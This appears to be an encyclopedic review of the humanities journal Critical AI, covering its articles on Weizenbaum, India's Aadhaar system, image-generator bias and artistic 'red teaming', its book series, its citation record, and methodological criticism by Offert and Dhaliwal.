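Luke Fernandez, a political theorist, wrote "Endangered Judgment: Joseph Weizenbaum, Artificial Intelligence, and the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason". Weizenbaum was the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote ELIZA, the early chatbot that gave the ELIZA effect its name, and then became one of his field's fiercest critics. He was born in Germany, and the conduct of German academics under Hitler troubled him. According to *Judging Computation*, he said he could not sit by and watch MIT behave in the same way.

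Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, a contrast he took from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. After reading the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, in which officials attached percentages to the risks and returns of each option, she wrote that they "did not judge; they calculated". Calculating is working out the best means to a goal by rules already fixed, while judging is deciding what matters in the case at hand, including whether the goal is worth having, and answering for the decision. "Instrumental reason", a phrase Weizenbaum took from the philosopher Max Horkheimer, is reasoning about means alone. The imperialism in Fernandez's title is the spread of instrumental reason into decisions where the ends are in dispute. He warns that people who let machine logic replace judgment lose their understanding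 of context and their responsibility to one another.

This is close to the distinction between reckoning and judgment that Newfield took from Brian Cantwell Smith, but Weizenbaum's version depends less on what computers can do. He thought computers ought not to do some things *even if they could*. John McCarthy, who helped name the field, once asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum could answer "nothing" and still object to a computer on the bench, because a defendant is owed a judgment from someone who can be held accountable for it.

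The calculators in Arendt's example were human beings, so putting a person in charge does not guarantee judgment. An official may simply follow a script. Calculation is also sometimes better than judgment. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons in 1954 and found that simple statistical formulas usually predicted outcomes such as reoffending at least as well as experts did. If a formula is better at predicting who will reoffend, a parole board that ignores it for the sake of human judgment keeps some people in prison needlessly.

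Fernandez's best answer is that a decision requires more than a prediction. A formula may estimate a prisoner's chance of reoffending at 20 percent, but it can't determine whether that is high enough to keep them locked up. The problem arises when an agency writes the cut-off into the software and then tells the prisoner that the computer decided.

Vadde reviews two popular books, *AI Snake Oil* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and *Co-Intelligence* by Ethan Mollick. According to the journal, she shows how both get past the noise about AI to assess what it can and cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor are most critical of software that is supposed to predict what will happen to individual people, while Mollick, who teaches at a business school, urges readers to try chatbots on nearly everything they do. Narayanan is also an associate editor of *Critical AI*, so the journal was reviewing a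 book by one of its own editors.

Fernandez is less hostile to AI than his title suggests. In posts from July 2025, he compared critics of AI to film critics, who dislike particular films without rejecting cinema. He also doubted that Weizenbaum or his successors had explained AI away, since people remain enchanted by it.

### Data and the state in India

"Genealogies of Knowledge Production: Information, Data, and Algorithmic World-Making", by the anthropologist Mankekar, covers India's development projects through to Aadhaar, the national identity system, in which a failed match can leave a family without food. A genealogy, in the sense scholars take from Michel Foucault, is a history of how something that now seems natural came to be. Mankekar uses this approach to argue that data are never neutral and that India's colonial past still shapes how the state collects and uses them.

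Aadhaar gives each resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. More than a billion people have one, and many need it to collect subsidised grain. Its link to colonial rule is unusually direct. William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal, began taking handprints in 1858 to hold a contractor to an agreement. Francis Galton, whom Goodlad had named in the first issue as an ancestor of statistical prediction, later relied on Herschel's prints in his own fingerprint research. After independence, the government needed figures for its five-year plans, and the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis built a national sample survey to supply them. Indian officials had long used records to learn about people by the time Aadhaar began in 2009.

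A genealogy can show that things might have gone differently, but judging what the system does to people now requires other evidence, which is mixed. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomised study of food rations in the state of Jharkhand, where some areas began to require an Aadhaar check before others. The check did not by itself reduce theft from the programme, and people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10 percent of their benefits. But the same economists had found that an earlier scheme in Andhra Pradesh, which used fingerprint smartcards for wages and pensions, got money to people faster and with less theft.

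Both schemes read fingerprints and have the same colonial ancestry. An important difference is that officials in Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card. Mankekar is right that a database reflects decisions about who counts. But in Jharkhand, people were hurt by a recent decision about what a shopkeeper should do when the machine finds no match.

### Taking image generators apart

"Unmaking AI", by Munn, Liam Magee, Vanicka Arora and Awais Hameed Khan, is the most practical article of the volume and offers a method for examining image generators that goes beyond surface measures of bias. An investigator looks at the business ecosystem around the model, then at its training data, then at the pictures it makes. Munn, Magee and Arora had tried an earlier version on Stable Diffusion in a 2023 preprint, *Unmaking AI Imagemaking*.

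Stable Diffusion shows why all three steps are necessary. In 2023, Bloomberg used it to generate thousands of portraits of people in different jobs. Women made up about 3 percent of its "judges", although 34 percent of American judges were women. A bias metric measures only this gap, but an investigator can learn more from the training data. The model learned from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web pictures with the text that website owners had attached to them, and its developers favoured pictures that another program had scored as attractive. Nobody had checked whether the pictures labelled "judge" resembled real judges. Stability AI's business strategy explains why nobody had to. The company released the model for anyone to download and alter, which attracted users quickly but left no one able to correct all the copies.

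An investigator who sees only a model's outputs will probably propose fixing those outputs. Google did something like this when it tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got images of Black and Asian men in Nazi-era uniforms, and Google suspended the generation of all images of people. The tuning had improved the proportions, but the model still could not distinguish a request for a typical judge from a request about a particular army.

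The method works best when developers disclose their training images. Researchers could search LAION-5B because its makers had published it, but most large developers do not disclose which images they use, so anyone applying the framework to a closed model may have to guess at the middle step. The last step also makes it tempting to build a theory on one striking picture. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) criticise this habit across the field in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*.

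Kemper (2025), in *Generative AI, Everyday Aesthetic Production and the Imperial Mode of Living*, examines the promise to customers that anyone can use image generators to make endless pictures instantly and without effort. Kemper argues that this fantasy of frictionlessness hides the environmental damage and adds to it, since people who don't notice the damage make more pictures. The "imperial mode of living" is Ulrich Brand and Markus Wissen's term for consumer comforts that depend directly on environmental destruction and resource extraction. Kemper is concerned about the people who live near the mines, whereas Allison and DeRewal had worried about what students lose when research has no friction.

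Kemper also describes a cultural harm, using the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's term "informational entropy". He argues that as people come to depend on the same few systems, their pictures grow more alike and it becomes harder to imagine doing without the technology. Some evidence supports the claim about similarity, at least in writing. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), people who got story ideas from an LLM wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories resembled one another more. The higher ratings are a problem for Kemper's argument, because they mean customers are getting something they value and not only a fantasy.

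The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group, or ARRG!, uses the same generators and tries to make them malfunction. "Red teaming" is a term from the military and computer security for attacking your own side's system to find its weaknesses. In "Cultural Red Teaming", three artists from the group use it for what the journal calls a playful critique of creativity and control. One member, Eryk Salvaggio, asks image generators for pictures of noise. These programs make a picture by starting from random speckle and removing it step by step, so he is asking for the thing they are built to remove, and they produce abstract smears and tangles. Salvaggio exhibits the fault instead of reporting it to the company to be fixed, as a security tester would, because it lets people see a process that a successful picture conceals.

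### The four series

The journal has also begun to gather work into continuing series, each with its own editor. The best documented is *Virtuality, Embodiment, and Meaning-Making in AI Technologies*, edited by Alexa Alice Joubin of George Washington University, whose call for papers dates from February 2026. Joubin asks how talking to a chatbot differs from meeting a character in a novel or a play. The call gives the example of a film costume made of vinyl, craft foam and metallic paint, which becomes heavy iron armour within the story. The audience accepts the armour as iron while knowing it is foam. Chatbot users may be doing something similar, but a chatbot, unlike an actor playing Hamlet, answers when they speak to it.

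Joubin also asks whether meaning could come from text alone, and whether the usual criticism of AI for lacking a body should be strengthened or "re-appraised". The option to re-appraise it is welcome in a journal whose editor has firmly taken one side in the dispute over whether LLMs understand. The essays will be open access, and authors may send proposals at any time. The call lists no published essays.

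Duke University Press lists only the subjects and editors of the other three series. Marit J. MacArthur of the University of California, Davis, edits the one on generative AI and writing in higher education. John Modern of Franklin & Marshall College edits "Generative AI and/as Religion", a title that could refer both to what believers do with chatbots and to the idea that enthusiasm about AI is itself a kind of faith. Michael Szalay of the University of California, Irvine, edits "AI's Cultures of Value".

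## How the journal has been received, cited and criticised

Duke University Press gives no citation counts on *Critical AI*'s page, and no dated count for any of its articles has been found elsewhere. The available evidence of the journal's influence is a small number of individual citations and reuses, most of them from 2023 and 2024.

It is also unclear whether the journal is in Scopus or Web of Science, the two main subscription citation databases. Duke University Press lists both on its page for *American Literature*, while its page for *Critical AI* has no list of indexes. This suggests that neither database covers *Critical AI*, but the evidence is weak because the page is partly out of date and still gives Meredith Whittaker's old employer.

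Indexing affects a journal's prestige and also whether studies of its field include it. *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, for example, takes its sample of articles from Scopus, so it leaves out any journal that Scopus doesn't index, however relevant.

### Why counts would be hard to compare

Comparing even a reliable citation count for Critical AI with one from computer science would mean little, because the fields publish and cite differently. Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, often post their papers online before review, and cite one another within months. Humanities scholars write more slowly and cite more books. The best-known measure, the impact factor, is the average number of citations in one year to articles the journal published in the previous two years. It therefore leaves out later citations, such as one in a 2028 book by a historian who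 read Hogan's essay in 2024.

Clerical mistakes also matter when an article has only a few citations. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, which Lauren Klein of Emory University wrote with seven colleagues, has about 180 references. Its January 2026 version cites Malevé and Sluis in the text but omits them from the reference list, so a database that indexes only the list will miss the citation. A mistake can also give a citation to the wrong paper. Offert and Dhaliwal discuss BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models, but cite a 2013 paper about an unrelated benchmark for databases.

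Previews make the citation count even less certain. Conrad's "Blueprint" appeared on the journal's blog in July 2023, on another organisation's site that November, and in the journal in 2024. A database that tracks only the journal version will miss citations of the other two.

Readers without a university library have good reason to cite the free previews. Free access to issue 4.1 is temporary, and the journal asks readers on its homepage to encourage their libraries to subscribe. Leonard found in 2024 that papers in the field were "typically paywalled" and that the public could find little of the field's other work online. The previews probably bring the journal more readers but reduce its recorded citations.

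The journal's name also causes confusion. Michele Elam's "Poetry Will Not Optimize; or, What Is Literature to AI?", which won the Norman Foerster Prize for 2023, appeared in the *American Literature* issue that Raley and Rhee edited, but anyone searching for "Critical AI" could easily attribute it to Goodlad's journal.

### What people have used

Conrad's article has circulated most widely. eCampus News reposted a University of Kansas story about it in September 2023. On 30 November, NORRAG, a Geneva-based network on international education policy, republished the article's preview as Conrad (2023), *A Blueprint For An AI Bill of Rights For Education*, in a series on the digitalisation of education.

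The EngageAI Institute, a research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), went further and built on Conrad's work. In *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators*, Amendola, Bass and colleagues (2024) say that they "drew inspiration" from both Conrad and the White House document that Conrad had started from. They cite the blog for Conrad's work. They propose six rights for schoolteachers, with initials that spell SAFE-AI: support, agency, fairness, equitable access, advocacy and information.

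In Amendola and colleagues' version, agency closely follows Conrad's right to decide whether to use AI in one's own courses, and support includes the training Conrad asked for. But they also changed the proposal a good deal, adding a right of access to high-quality AI tools for teachers and students and leaving out the separate list of students' rights. Conrad wanted the White House principles made law, while Amendola and colleagues define a right as a justified claim on others, which may or may not have legal force.

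The journal has influenced a task force outside its usual circle, at EngageAI, one of the NSF's AI institutes. Leonard excludes these institutes from critical AI studies because their researchers tend to ask how AI can do good, not whether it can. The task force began from the observation that many educators already wanted to use AI tools, and it took from Conrad the ideas that would help them do so on better terms.

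Scholars have mostly cited the journal's introductions to show that a field exists. *(Un)stable diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024) introduces a special issue of the *Journal of Digital Social Research* about publicity and generative AI. It gives four references for "critical AI studies", including Bode and Goodlad, and Raley and Rhee. It cites Bode and Goodlad to direct readers to the field and does not discuss the journal's arguments about data at that point.

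Klein and colleagues likewise cite Goodlad's opening essay to give an example of a new journal. Their paper is the clearest case of the journal's work reaching computer science, since they include computer scientists and prepared it for FAccT, the leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. But they complain that humanities research on AI is "rarely read or cited beyond humanities fields". They cite an earlier review of FAccT papers that classed 11 percent as philosophy and found no other humanities discipline prominent enough for its own category. Klein also sits on the advisory board of *Critical AI*, so the citation doesn't show that computer scientists are finding the journal on their own.

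Citation databases don't record when teachers assign an article, even if they assign it for years. But teachers may have trouble getting this journal into computer science courses. Klein and colleagues point to a 2021 study of AI ethics syllabuses in which Deborah Raji, now one of the journal's associate editors, and two co-authors criticised such courses for not assigning readings from outside computer science.

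Critics seldom review an academic journal as a whole. City Tech Library, at a public college in New York, recommended the first issue to its readers, but its notice repeats the publisher's description of the journal and does not assess the articles.

### Offert and Dhaliwal on the field's method

The most serious criticism comes from Fabian Offert of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal of the University of Basel. They criticise the method of critical AI studies in general, not this journal. They cite Hogan's article once, in a list of works that ask whether generative AI is bad or harmful and often conclude that it is. Both are part of the field and wrote for the *American Literature* issue, and they say that they are criticising themselves too.

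Offert and Dhaliwal complain that critics generalise from single outputs. A scholar types a prompt, gets something absurd, and judges the technology by it. They cite older image generators, which added extra fingers when asked for "a perfect human hand with five fingers". Many critics built arguments on this error, but newer generators draw hands properly, so it no longer supports those arguments.

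Offert and Dhaliwal trace the habit to a careless reading of Alan Turing. In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Testing that prediction requires averaging the results of many conversations. (Offert and Dhaliwal seem to reverse the odds, giving the machine a 70 percent chance of winning, but this doesn't affect their point.) They argue that critics of a program that may answer the same question differently each time need to consider the spread of its answers. They want humanities scholars to remember that "even the best anecdote is a sample", but not to copy engineers' benchmarks.

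They are right about claims of frequency, but one output is enough to prove that something *can* happen, and sometimes a critic only needs to prove that. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer relies on it, the client has a grievance whether the error rate is 30 percent or 0.1 percent.

Offert and Dhaliwal also object to critics treating neural networks as black boxes, a term from cybernetics for devices whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. They accept that nobody can easily tell what a neural network does by looking at its weights. But they argue that engineers build each new model from methods with a known history, and sometimes put entire older models inside it. Critics who declare a model entirely unknowable can only feed it prompts and guess, and they end up with "folk theories" that have little to do with the technology.

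Companies also benefit when people think their products are mysterious. Offert and Dhaliwal quote IBM's website, which says that not even the engineers who create such an algorithm can explain how it reached a result. They connect this with "criti-hype", criticism that helps advertise a technology by exaggerating its power. The term comes from Lee Vinsel, another of the journal's associate editors. Still, they are a little hard on people who study commercial systems, who can't read a history that nobody has published.

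Finally, Offert and Dhaliwal argue that critics still use a model of harm from earlier, deterministic software. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, so a critic who finds a bad result can reasonably look for the rule that produced it. They give Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* as a hugely influential example of this criticism. They don't dispute that the problems Noble found are structural, but they ask how a critic could establish this now, when a chatbot varies its answers and companies constantly try out different versions on different users. The system may also have changed by the time a reader repeats the experiment.

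They suggest following the "pipelines" through which data and models flow into one another, rather than imagining a "stack" of fixed components in which one faulty part explains the whole failure. Leonard gives similar advice for a more practical reason. Critics depend on excitement about AI for their funding even as they argue that the excitement is unjustified, so work on "AI" in general may go out of fashion with the word. Leonard suggests they write "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is".

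### Which of the journal's articles this affects

The journal's authors had already done some of what Offert and Dhaliwal ask for. At least a year earlier, Malevé and Sluis put "pipeline" in the title of their article and followed photographs from the camera to the trained model. Offert and Dhaliwal don't cite it. "Unmaking AI", which came out later, answers the complaint about black boxes well because, as *Critical AI* notes, Munn and his co-authors examine business ecosystems and training data as well as the pictures.

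"Cultural Red Teaming" is more open to Offert and Dhaliwal's criticism, since they use almost the same phrase, "humanities red teaming", for the practice they want to stop. Salvaggio's pictures of noise are better than most examples of this practice, because he used his knowledge of how the generators work to choose the prompt. But the pictures illustrate one technique for making images, and readers will learn less from them about generators that use a different one.

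The complaint about deterministic software doesn't apply to Costanza-Chock's example of the airport scanner. The scanner uses the same standard body every time, so a single passenger's experience can reveal the fault. The complaint does apply when a critic reasons the same way about a chatbot. The teaching guide from Goodlad's team does this to some extent when it uses Google's false answer about Barack Obama to illustrate what goes wrong with AI search. The guide also includes a larger test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, which is much better evidence.

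Hogan's argument about oil companies, Mankekar's about the Indian state and most of Conrad's rights don't depend on a model's outputs, so the complaints about method mostly don't apply to them. Another question that Offert and Dhaliwal ask, "who is this argument for?", is a stronger objection to Hogan's article. Most readers in critical AI studies already believe that technology is political and that its present politics are exploitative, so another article that concludes "technology is bad" changes few minds. Conrad wrote for teachers and administrators who had decisions to make, which probably helps explain why they took up the article.

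The journal also has a weakness that Offert and Dhaliwal do not describe. Goodlad's team and Fredrikzon claim that LLMs cannot tell true from false. They inferred this from how the models learn, not from one silly answer, and a critic who knows some of the technical background can make that mistake just as easily. Paying more attention to how the models work, as Offert and Dhaliwal recommend, will not prevent it unless critics also test what the models can do.

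### What "critical" means

*What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?* (Sano-Franchini, 2026) criticises the definition of critical thinking that Goodlad used in the first issue. That definition, from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, is roughly the objective and rational analysis of evidence in order to form a judgment. Sano-Franchini, who teaches at West Virginia University, agrees that "critical" need not mean hostile but finds the definition too broad to be useful. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer for mistakes and rewrites the prompt has analysed evidence and formed a judgment. People do this every day without a university course, so it can't be what makes a scholar's approach critical.

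Sano-Franchini would use "critical" as it is used in critical theory, the tradition that Max Horkheimer named in 1937. Critical scholars in this tradition question the existing social order. They ask who built a technology, who profits and who is harmed, and they try to change what they find. Sano-Franchini therefore finds it hard to see how anyone who treats the adoption of generative AI as compulsory could be taking a critical approach.

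This definition is sharper, but it carries a political commitment. A scholar could study the labour, money and environmental damage involved, still decide that a school should adopt the technology, and find that colleagues doubted whether the work was critical. Goodlad's definition leaves room for scholars to recommend adoption. In practice, the journal is closer to Sano-Franchini's position than its editor's definition suggests. Its mission statement commits it to "antiracist, decolonial, and democratic political practices", and its contributors write about mines, colonial records and underpaid workers far more often than about how to check a chatbot's answers.

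Sano-Franchini also doubts that generative AI will become ubiquitous, partly because "these technologies are not improving". That claim was doubtful when the paper was written in 2025, and the mathematical proofs of October 2026 have made it untenable. The narrower definition can be defended without it, because questions about who profits and who pays are at least as pressing when the technology works.
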